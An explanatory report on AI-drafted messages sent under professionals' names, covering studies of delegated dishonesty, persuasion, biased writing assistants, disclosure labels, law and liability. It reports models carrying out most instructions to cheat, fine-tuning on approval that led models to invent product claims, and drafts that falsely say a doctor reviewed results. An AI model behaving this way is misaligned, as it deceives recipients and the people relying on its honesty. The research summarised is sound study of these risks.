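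A manipulative draft can have several causes. Someone at the company may have asked for it, more or less openly. The developer may have trained the model to produce whatever keeps customers. Or the model may have a bias that nobody chose, although that is more likely to skew a doctor's advice than to lead to a made-up deadline.

### Asking for it without saying so

A manager who would never type "frighten her about her photos" might still set a goal of fewer cancellations. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether that kind of distance from the act makes people less honest. In a first experiment, 597 participants rolled a die ten times and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they rolled. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others delegated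 the reporting to a machine.

| How the participant handled the reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Picked example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the rates among those who did were nearly the same. People who wrote rules had to spell out the lie ("if I roll a 2, report a 6"), whereas people who turned the dial could leave the method to the machine.

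The 15% figure is not the best guide to deployers' behaviour, because they mostly instruct drafting assistants in words. When Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked for no more cheating from machines than from human assistants. But a written prompt can also state little more than a goal, and a company's dashboard may well have a control like the dial.

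The larger difference was in how often human and AI assistants obeyed. Human assistants carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of them, and Meta's Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. In a second task, where participants could under-report income to avoid a tax that went to the Red Cross, the models carried out roughly 60%. A nurse who ghostwrites for a physician may refuse to write something misleading, whereas these models usually complied with instructions to cheat.

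Those models are from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones may not refuse more often, since the oldest of the four, GPT-4, responded best to added warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity helped less than a flat prohibition placed right after the user's instruction: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." A company could likewise forbid its assistant to mention any deadline that isn't in the offer's terms, but the company writes the instructions and may itself want the deadline mentioned.

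The experiments also had no person reading the output before it took effect. A human agent who sees a manipulative draft can refuse to send it. But because she didn't ask for the manipulation and her manager didn't write it, each can feel that somebody else is responsible for the lie.

### Training on what wins

Training a model on which messages succeed can make its drafts manipulative even if no one asks for manipulation. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, this way. For the sales version, a model wrote two pitches for a product from its Amazon description. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty customers with different short biographies, who commented on the pitches and picked one. The researchers then trained the model on the winning pitch and, in the variant discussed below, also on predicting the customers' comments. They repeated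 the exercise with campaign statements for simulated voters and posts about news articles for simulated readers.

After training, each model competed against its untrained version, so a 50% win rate would mean no improvement. GPT-4o checked the messages for misrepresentation of the product in one task and for disinformation in the other two.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
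|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one pitch for a watch case, the trained model added that the material was soft, flexible silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Such a claim could count as a deceptive practice under American consumer law. The models made claims like this despite instructions to stay truthful.

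El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which make the changes sound larger than they were. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose by 14%, from about 23 in 1,024 to about 27. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but sold hardly any better, while Llama's social media posts became more accurate and won more readers. With a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts, misrepresentation in sales again rose on average, but election disinformation did not. Training on approval can therefore make a model more deceptive, but it doesn't always.

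The gains carried over to human participants, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), almost exactly the same rate as simulated customers.

The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they had no way to punish an invented detail. Real customers sometimes can, as El and Zou acknowledge, because they know things from elsewhere or find out when the parcel arrives. The woman with the photos is closer to the simulated customers. She can't see what the company offers other people, and if she stays, she may never learn about the 90 days. A model trained on which chats ended with the customer staying would count the manipulative draft as a success. (An assistant trained on what senders approve has problems of its own.)

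Developers have put up some barriers to training models for persuasion. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune an OpenAI model on election data, the company's system rejected the data, but they report no comparable restriction on training for sales.

### A slant that nobody chose

A draft influences its sender first. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Their posts, as judged by 500 other people, leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

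Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others from the same group followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In the first, as Dolan (2026) recounts in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, participants wrote about standardised tests in schools. Some saw suggestions of about 24 words in favour of the tests, which they could accept by pressing a key. Their attitudes ended up nearly half a point more favourable to the tests, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. A plain list of the same arguments had a weaker effect.

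In the second experiment, the researchers measured attitudes weeks in advance and used other topics, such as the death penalty and fracking. They warned some participants about the assistant's bias before the writing task and told others about it straight afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift in attitudes, and most participants thought the assistant was balanced and had not influenced them.

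Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, called this "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. One test for manipulation is whether a message would still work if people knew about its influence. The suggestions passed this test, but influence that people can't shake off even when they know about it has bypassed their judgment. Failing the test is good evidence of manipulation, but passing it means little unless people could also have resisted the influence.

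A doctor might pick up a slant in the same way. If her drafts always suggest physiotherapy before a scan, she may come to think of that as the normal order. But she can weigh the drafts against her training and experience, and most people have neither on fracking. The experiments also measured only the short-term effects of deliberately biased tools.

AI drafts can also distort how readers see the sender when the AI hasn't been set up to favour a view. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the writer's paragraph, notes or rating alone, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Writers edited only 23% of the AI versions, mostly lightly, and preferred the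 AI version to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. Readers who didn't know AI was involved rated the writers of the AI-assisted versions as more extreme in their views (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confident (by 7.8). They also thought these writers were friendlier and better educated.

Most writers had said they did not want to seem more extreme. Yet when Röttger and colleagues warned a new group of writers about such effects, the group edited no more often and liked the AI versions just as much. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't help significantly either. Generating several versions and automatically selecting the one closest to the writer's own position cut the exaggeration by 55%. But writers then preferred the AI version in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, because the selected versions also sounded less clear and confident. A developer who wants senders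 to like the drafts therefore has little reason to use this method.

Small shifts could add up when many people read each other's messages. According to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026), researchers found that models changed the direction of social media posts even when told to keep the meaning. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) adds a mathematical model of the spread. In a simplified version, people keep adjusting their opinions, giving weight w to what they read and 1 − w to their own starting view. If AI shifts every message by an amount d, each person's opinion eventually moves by

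**d × w / (1 − w)**

When w is 0.8, a shift of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 grows to 0.08. Patients rarely read each other's portal messages, so this growth matters more for colleagues who learn from one another's replies.

Warnings can work when people talk with a chatbot directly. Orchinik and Rand had 3,208 Americans talk with one that tried to change their political views. A short notice that such systems can be prompted to persuade, and may present information selectively, cut the change in opinion by 48%. Also telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no significant further difference. These people knew they were talking to a machine and could treat its arguments with suspicion, whereas a writer who has accepted a suggestion, or merely written alongside it, may regard the view as their own. Telling recipients about the AI is a separate remedy that these warnings to writers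 do not test.

### Persuasive drafts and accurate ones

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, most of which had instructions to change the person's mind. The researchers then used AI to fact-check 466,769 of the models' claims and validated this method against professional fact-checkers.

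Models were most persuasive when they used facts and evidence, or claims that looked like them. Models told to focus on information moved opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. But the instruction to focus on information also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. Across all conditions, it averaged fewer than six checkable claims per conversation, and 16% were inaccurate.

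The false claims don't seem to have increased persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce a lot of evidence probably makes false claims because it runs out of good evidence. This is fairly encouraging, since a company or clinic could remove the false claims from its drafts without losing much persuasive force. But if it only tracks how many customers stay or how many patients refill a prescription, it will have no reason to look for false claims.

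A drafted message is also shorter than these conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a single 200-word message from the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. So a portal reply is less persuasive than a live customer service chat, although the single messages still moved opinions by about seven points. Giving the models information about the person added less than one point. Personal information could well matter more in a doctor's message, because "your father had his stroke at your age" is a far stronger reason than anything a model could infer from someone's political party and age.

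Models have improved since. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that models were more persuasive than skilled people with strong incentives to win.

### When the message comes from someone the recipient trusts

In most of these persuasion experiments, people knew they were talking to a machine, which gave them a reason to be cautious. A patient who gets an AI-drafted message from her doctor has no such reason. She assumes the doctor knows her case, has a duty to her and gains nothing by misleading her. She is usually right, and much of the value of having a doctor comes from being able to rely on this.

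Röttger and colleagues ran the closest test of AI text under a human sender. They gave 802 readers 20 pence each and let them pass some of it to the writer of a paragraph. The writer would receive three times the amount and could send some back, so passing on more money showed more trust. Readers passed on 1.6 pence more when the paragraph was AI-written. In a separate experiment with 7,996 readers, AI-written paragraphs shifted opinions by 1.4 points more than the writers' own. Both effects depended on how much the AI had changed the impression the writer made. When it had changed that impression a lot, readers passed on 2.5 pence more and their opinions shifted by 2.9 points more, but when the change was little, the extra trust was small and the extra persuasion disappeared.

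Those writers were strangers with opinions about politics, and none of the experiments described here used text sent under a doctor's or coach's name. A direct test would send patients the same advice in the doctor's own words and in a drafted version, both under her name, and record what the patients did. The effect could be smaller than among strangers, because patients already trust their doctor and polished wording adds little, or larger, because they act on what she writes and seldom check it.

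The confidence that AI drafting adds to a message may matter more than the trust it adds. Patients reasonably treat a doctor's certainty as evidence. If a doctor thinks "I'd probably hold off on the scan for now" but approves a draft that reads "There's no need for a scan", the patient loses the doubt that might have made him write back when the pain got worse.

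## Telling recipients that AI drafted the message

The patient who read "There's no need for a scan" might have written back anyway if he had known that software drafted the sentence. A one-line label would have told him. Hospitals and companies hesitate to add such labels partly because they expect people to like and trust labelled messages less. Experiments suggest they are right, although the effect looks small for ordinary medical questions.

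### The Duke experiment

The most direct test comes from Duke University's health system in North Carolina. In late 2023, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues invited 2,511 members of a patient advisory committee to rate replies to invented portal messages, and 1,455 took part (*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, 2025).

Participants received three exchanges over three weeks. In one, the patient asked for a routine refill; in another, the patient asked about a drug's side effect; and in the third, about a scan that might show cancer. Either physicians or GPT-3.5 had written each reply, and physicians had checked the AI replies but changed very little. Each reply came with a notice that a person had written it, a notice that AI had, or no notice. The researchers assigned the 18 combinations at random, so some notices were false.

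| | Share satisfied with the exchange |
|---|---|
| Reply written by AI | 85.0% |
| Reply written by physicians | 75.6% |
| Notice naming a human author | 82.0% |
| No notice | 81.0% |
| Notice naming AI | 78.0% |

Participants mildly preferred the AI's replies, which tended to be longer and more detailed. On five-point scales, they rated these replies 0.30 points higher for satisfaction, 0.28 for usefulness and 0.43 for how cared for they felt. A notice that AI was used lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a notice that a human wrote the reply, and by 0.09 compared with no notice. The human notice made no significant difference compared with no notice, perhaps because people assume a person wrote to them unless told otherwise.

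The effects of author and notice seemed to be independent, so a hospital that moved from doctors' own unlabelled replies to labelled AI drafts would gain about 0.2 points (0.30 minus 0.09). Participants minded the AI notice no more in the exchange about possible cancer than in the one about a refill, although Cavalier and colleagues had expected seriousness to matter. They suggest that patients had not yet formed views about which uses are acceptable, or that the sample was too small to detect the difference.

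Nobody in the study was waiting for their own scan result, and someone who was might mind much more. The participants were volunteers with a median age of 57, and most had a degree.

A professional and an AI usually both contribute to a drafted message, so the most accurate notice credits both. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports an experiment in which about 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled as coming from a person, from AI, or from a person with AI. They rated the advice as less empathic and less reliable under either AI label than under the human label, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. They gave no visible credit for the person's involvement, rating advice with the mixed label no higher than advice labelled as coming from AI alone. A second study found the same pattern.

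### Emotional support and work

Telling people that AI wrote a supportive message can cancel the advantage of its better wording. USC (2024) describes an early experiment by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, in which people felt more heard after a reply from AI than after one from an untrained person. They felt less heard when they believed the reply came from AI, and the two effects were about the same size. With accurate labels, people felt equally heard by either, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. Matching an untrained person is useful for peer support, but a therapist's clients expect more.

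*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described emotional situations and received AI-written replies that were labeled as written by either a human or an AI. They rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they were labeled as human. The effect came mainly from replies that shared the person's feelings or expressed care.

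Some of Rubin's participants suspected that AI had helped with the replies labelled as human, and they felt less empathy and support from those replies. A client who wonders whether AI helped with an unusually polished email can therefore feel less supported, even if the therapist says nothing about it. *Generative AI as Third Agent* cites a similar finding on ready-made "smart replies" outside health care. People found a partner less cooperative when they thought AI had written the partner's messages.

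The losses of trust at work look larger. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed it did not help.

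In their own account, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), Schilke and Reimann explain that people trust the sender less because they still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work that AI has done seems less legitimate. Participants who liked technology also lost trust, but less of it.

### When someone finds out

In the same experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell more when someone else exposed the AI use than when users disclosed it themselves, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

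This doesn't mean that disclosure is always in the sender's interest. Let d be the trust that a sender loses by disclosing, x the trust lost if someone exposes the AI later, and p the chance of exposure. Silence costs p × x on average, so it is the cheaper choice for the sender whenever

**p < d / x**

If being found out harms the sender one and a half times as much as disclosing would (an invented ratio), the sender does better on average by staying silent as long as the chance of being found out is below two-thirds. For a single message the chance is surely lower than that, because recipients are not good at spotting AI text. In a 2023 study by Nov and colleagues, included in a review by Hu and colleagues, laypeople correctly classified replies as human or AI only about 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

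The chance that a recipient finds out that AI drafted a sender's messages grows over a long relationship. If each message carried a 1% risk of exposure, the total risk would pass two-thirds after about 110 messages. A news story about a hospital's software could also expose every sender there at once. A clinic that thinks only about its reputation therefore has more reason to tell patients it will treat for years than a patient it will write to once, even though both have an equal interest in knowing.

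### Why the loss differs by setting

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. Schilke and Reimann's percentages are for trust in a person or firm, while Duke's 0.13 points are for satisfaction with one exchange. On an average score of 4, a drop of 0.13 points would be about 3%.

The purpose of the message probably matters too. A correct answer to a patient's question about a refill is equally useful whoever wrote it. Condolences mainly show that the sender cares, and they are weaker evidence of that once the recipient learns that AI drafted them. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) cites experiments in which senders of thanks, apologies and condolences seemed less warm when their messages were labeled as AI-assisted. Recipients see AI use as a sign of low effort and insincerity, according to research cited in *Standard-Anchored Delegation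 in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026).

The Duke results only partly fit this explanation. A message about possible cancer calls for care as well as information, but the AI notice did no more harm there than in a reply to a refill request.

Recipients also expect different things from different senders. Students expect a professor to read their essays, and clients pay a designer to design, so AI replaces work they wanted that person to do. Many patients may already assume that a nurse or assistant handles routine messages. In customer service, where few customers care who typed the answer, the loss is probably smaller still, although none of these experiments tested this.

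### What patients know now

*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, published in August. Of the respondents, 46% were not sure whether their doctors or other providers had ever used AI in their care, 37% said they had not, and only 16% said they had.

By contrast, the American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices. The two figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that doctors are hiding their use of AI from most of their patients.

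The AMA's full report describes the 81% more loosely, as "awareness or use". The figure combines the 72% of physicians who used at least one of 17 applications with another 9% who were unsure which ones their practice offered. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care, which patients are unlikely to count as AI in their own care. Less than a fifth of physicians used AI to draft portal replies.

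The surveys also count different people. A physician who uses AI for one patient in fifty counts as a user, while the other 49 can correctly answer "no". The gap between 16% and 81% therefore can't measure how much AI use doctors fail to disclose. The 46% who were unsure are better evidence that patients lack information.

In the Pew survey by Yam and colleagues, 72% of respondents said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about AI in their care. The share who thought they should be told was 80% when AI explains laboratory results and 56% when it schedules appointments. The survey did not cover drafted replies, which can explain results or schedule appointments. More than half of respondents felt they had little or no say over whether providers use AI, and 63% wanted more say.

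### Arguments for and against disclosure

Cavalier and colleagues conclude that hospitals should tell patients when AI drafted a message, even though doing so slightly lowers satisfaction. They argue that the source of medical information is relevant to patients, and that doctors already know far more than their patients and should not add to that imbalance by hiding the source. Disclosure also lets a patient ask, "Did you look at my scan yourself?" Few patients would think to ask this without a notice.

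Some patients don't care whether their doctor tells them about using AI. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one said of AI, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me," and compared the doctor to a plumber. But another wanted to know whether AI had influenced the physician's opinion. A bioinformatician quoted in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* asked whether surgeons should also need permission to use a particular type of suture. Physicians in the same focus groups worried that notices would overwhelm patients and add to paperwork.

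The suture comparison works better for diagnosis than for messages. A message written as "I" gives the patient an impression of how much thought the sender gave her, which a suture doesn't. If a tool changes what she can reasonably infer from the message, she has a reason to know the tool was used.

A more serious objection is that a label could make patients ignore good advice. People in the medical advice experiment rated advice as less reliable when it carried an AI label, and a patient who reacts that way might keep taking a drug they should stop. Some caution makes sense if the doctor barely read the draft. But the label makes patients just as doubtful of a draft the doctor checked carefully, when they have less reason to be. The experiment measured ratings, so it is unknown how many patients would act differently.

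One compromise is to disclose in proportion to the stakes. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends telling patients when AI meaningfully influences diagnosis, treatment or counselling, or introduces uncertainties that a reasonable patient would consider important. By that standard, an AI-drafted explanation of a biopsy needs a notice, but a refill confirmation may not need one.

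Senders may be the wrong people to decide which messages need disclosure. When the AMA asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase trust in AI and its adoption, new disclosure requirements came last. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) reports more generally that readers were more likely than writers to think disclosure necessary. When the writer had used AI with little deliberate intent, readers saw more need for disclosure and writers saw less. Doctors who approve drafts out of habit may therefore be the least likely to disclose that AI wrote them.

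### Each message, a general notice, or on request

Patients see a notice on each message when it matters, but they will soon stop paying attention if the same line appears under every message. The notice should at least be short. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026) tested notices on news articles with 40 readers. A detailed account of the AI's role lowered trust, while a single line did not. Both kinds of notice made readers check sources more often, which would be good in medicine if it led patients to ask questions.

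Duke's patients preferred brevity too. In a follow-up survey, 893 of them ranked five notices, and 33% put the shortest first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Cavalier and colleagues say their health system is adopting it. However, the notice is inaccurate if Dr. T. only read a finished draft for twenty seconds and pressed send, because she did not write the message. "Software drafted this message and Dr. T. approved it" would be more accurate, though probably less popular. The people who wrote the five notices wanted patients to feel comfortable with automated tools, so patients may like the winning notice partly because they learn so little from it about what the doctor did.

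A general notice explains the practice once, early on, for example when a patient joins the portal. It can specify which messages the software drafts and what the doctor checks. In *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a focus group participant discussing portal messages wanted to know about the AI before seeing the doctor, to have time to think about it. But people skip such pages, and a patient who accepted a notice two years ago can't tell from it whether AI drafted the message she is reading now. Cavalier and colleagues also mention letting each patient choose whether to receive notices, which they consider ethically reasonable but hard to carry out.

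Telling recipients about AI drafting only when they ask is the least burdensome approach, but it depends on the recipient becoming suspicious. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, studied such suspicion at the Indian crisis line before its counsellors had AI drafts. In the 1,157 conversations where clients suspected AI, at least 250 clients said they wanted a human, and two said they wanted AI.

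Counsellors offered reassurance in 975 of these conversations, with messages such as "I assure you; this is not ai!" Afterwards, 55% of the clients seemed less suspicious and another 28% moved on. In the other 182, counsellors returned to the client's problem without answering, and 52% of those clients kept pressing, became frustrated or left. A direct answer seems to work much better, at least when it is true. Once the same counsellors can send AI drafts, that reassurance may be false, and it would then mislead a client who asked "please don't lie".

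### "I have reviewed your results"

A draft written in the sender's voice can contain false statements about the sender. Suppose a patient asks about last week's blood test, and the software retrieves the results and drafts "I have reviewed your results, and everything looks fine." The doctor finds the draft plausible and sends it without opening the results. Even if the results are fine, the patient now wrongly believes that a doctor has looked at them.

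An AI label doesn't correct the false belief that a doctor reviewed the results. A patient who reads "written with the support of automated tools" will probably assume that the software helped only with the wording. In this case, the software also reviewed the results, and the doctor just approved the text. The false belief can do harm, because a patient who thinks a doctor has already considered his slightly low haemoglobin has little reason to mention that he has been short of breath.

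Some first-person statements need more care than others. Few patients take "I'm sorry to hear that" as a report of the doctor's feelings, and a clinic would gain little by banning it. "I've been thinking about what you told me" needs more care in therapy, where the client may value the thinking more than the advice. Claims about actions, such as reviewing a scan, calling a pharmacy or speaking to a colleague, matter in every setting because people rely on them when deciding what to do next.

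If a draft says the sender has done something she hasn't, such as looking at a patient's test results, she can delete the sentence or make it true. Opening the results before sending the message is the better choice if the patient asked about them. The deployer can also instruct the model not to describe anything the sender has done, felt or remembered. A draft could then say "Your haemoglobin was 12.9" and leave the doctor to add that she has looked at the result.

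Software could check some of these claims. Hospital record systems log who opens which part of a chart, so a program could search a draft for "I have reviewed" and warn the doctor if she hasn't opened the results. This is far easier than judging whether medical advice is right, but it can't show whether she read the results carefully. Logs also can't show whether a therapist has been thinking about a client.

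Automatic notices can have the same fault. The San Diego draft described earlier ended with a statement that a named employee had reviewed and edited it, before anyone had done so. If the employee sends the draft unchanged, the patient receives a false statement about how the message was written.

### The rules in December 2026

California's AB 3030 is the American law that deals most directly with these messages. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare*, and covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate clinical information to patients. These providers must tell patients that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a person. Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI* (2024) notes that the duty applies to every such message,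 even if the patient has received one before. The law does not cover messages about scheduling or billing.

The California Legislature's *California AB 3030* (2024) also exempts any message "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider". The exemption was added late, and the Medical Board of California (2024) listed it among that summer's amendments. It removes the duty to give notice for nearly all the drafts described in this report, since a doctor or nurse approves them before they go out. A draft that only an unlicensed office assistant has checked would still need a notice. Physicians who break the rules answer to the state's medical boards.

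A 2025 Texas law, HB 149, requires health care providers to disclose AI used in a patient's care by the date of the service, except in emergencies. How it applies to an AI-drafted portal reply is less clear than in California. Also in 2025, Illinois barred AI from conducting therapeutic communication directly with clients but allowed therapists to use it for administrative messages, such as those about scheduling.

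Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets out transparency duties that have applied since 2 August 2026. Developers must design an AI system so that people who interact with it directly know it is AI. A drafting assistant interacts with the sender, who already knows this, so the duty probably doesn't require telling the recipient.

Developers must also mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A patient reading a portal message would not see the mark, and it may not survive if a doctor copies or edits the text.

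Deployers must label AI text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it or has editorial control, as SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* explains. This duty covers published text, so it doesn't apply to a private reply about someone's knee. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are meant to clarify this and the other transparency duties. The Commission approved their content on 20 July, but they won't apply until it formally adopts them in every EU language.

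A European patient may therefore get an AI-drafted message with no visible notice, unless national law requires disclosure. In Italy, Article 7 of Law 132/2025 requires providers to tell patients whenever they use AI in their care, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*.

### Does review make disclosure unnecessary?

California's exemption makes sense if the purpose of a notice is to warn patients about text that nobody has checked. A doctor who reads the message can correct it, and the patient can reply to her. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to pay doctors to read AI messages, because a notice isn't required on messages a professional has read.

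That reasoning depends on how well doctors review, and the evidence on medical drafts suggests that they often approve text with little checking and miss omissions. The exemption sets no minimum standard for review, so a doctor who only skims the message between appointments apparently qualifies. The lawyer Carolyn Metnick mentions concerns that the exemption could give patients "a false sense of security", and advises providers to make sure review doesn't become a formality.

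Draft European guidelines on public-interest text set a stricter condition for a similar exemption. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026), AI-generated text needs a label unless it has had genuine editorial oversight with clear accountability, and a human "check" is not enough. California could adopt that standard for medical messages, though somebody would have to define it. A minimum number of edits would be a poor test, because a doctor could meet it by changing only the greeting, and a good draft may need no changes.

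Even if review caught every error, a patient might still want to know whether his doctor thought about his case or approved an answer that software had already worked out, and he couldn't tell from the message. Reviewed messages are exempt from the notice, yet he is most likely to be mistaken about these because they come under the name of someone he knows. The notice appears on unreviewed automatic messages, which he may already have guessed no doctor wrote.

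A better rule might require a notice on reviewed messages too, but let the clinic describe the review: "Software drafted this message. Dr. Lee read it and checked your blood results." The clinic could say this only if Dr. Lee had done it, so it would still have an incentive to have messages reviewed. However, the experiment on mixed labels suggests that patients may give her little credit for the review.

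## Responsibility for harmful advice

Suppose the doctor in the ibuprofen example sends the draft unchanged. The man takes ibuprofen for three days, then spends a week in hospital with a bleeding ulcer. He could seek compensation from the doctor, the clinic that employs her, or the companies that made the drafting assistant. In the United States and England, the claim against the doctor is probably the easiest to win, even if much of the fault lies with others.

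### The claim against the doctor

Medical malpractice is usually a form of negligence. The patient has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the patient suffered damage. *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, in the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, applies these four elements to software that writes up consultations. AI-drafted replies don't seem to need a different test.

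Duty is simple here. He is her patient and she answered his medical question, so it makes no difference that software chose the words.

Whether the doctor breached her duty of care depends on what a reasonably careful family doctor would have done in the same circumstances. When there is a draft, this largely depends on what a reasonable reviewer would have noticed. The patient mentioned the dark stools in his message, so the doctor could see that the draft ignored them without opening anything else. Finding the apixaban took one more click. A court would probably expect her to check a 71-year-old's medicines before approving ibuprofen, but her lawyer could at least argue that the clinic's software had sorted the message as a general question and left out the medication list.

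The lawyer could also argue that reasonable doctors often miss errors in drafts. In a simulation described by the trade magazine Medical Economics, all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply containing an error. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) makes a similar point about AI advice in general. If clinicians can't realistically catch most of a system's errors, and their employer has told them that it performs better than they do, a patient may struggle to prove that missing an error was negligent. That defence would work better for a doctor who missed an obscure drug interaction than for one who missed dark stools, and a court doesn't have to accept a common failing as reasonable care.

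Causation is hard to prove here because the man may already have been bleeding on Tuesday. He would have to show that a proper reply would, more likely than not, have prevented at least part of his injury. He could argue that the ibuprofen made the bleeding worse, or that treatment that night would have stopped it sooner. The doctor would counter that the man would have needed hospital care anyway.

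The damage is clear in this case. But if the man's daughter had read the message and driven him to hospital at once, he would have had little to claim, even though the doctor would have been just as careless. Negligence law therefore deals with only a small share of bad messages. Medical boards can discipline a doctor before anyone gets hurt, so they could in principle deal with more.

### What the stored draft proves

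If a doctor sends an AI-drafted message unchanged and the clinic keeps no records, the message looks like her own work. If the clinic kept the draft, comparing it with the sent message will show that she changed nothing. Access logs may also show how long she had the message open and whether she looked at the chart. It would be damaging evidence if she had the message open for nine seconds and never looked at the chart. Having it open for two minutes would help her a little, though a log can't show what she read or thought.

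The same records could help her shift some of the blame. A stored prompt would show that the model never received the medication list, which the clinic had chosen to leave out. It would also show that the model did receive the mention of dark stools, which points to a fault in the product. Edits can count for or against her. If she had added "Call us if it gets worse", that would show that she read the draft, but also that she had a chance to notice what was missing.

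In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, Etkin and Joralemon (2026) advise clinicians to document their reasoning when they accept or reject an algorithm's suggestion. This makes sense for a difficult prescription, but doing it for forty portal messages a day would use up the time the drafts were supposed to save. A button that records "reviewed" would be quicker, but it would provide very little evidence that the clinician had checked the draft.

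### The employer

An employer is usually liable for negligence that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This is called *vicarious liability*. It helps patients because a clinic or its insurer can pay compensation. However, *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) explains that the patient must first establish that the employee was at fault. The finding of negligence is therefore against the doctor, even if the clinic pays all the compensation.

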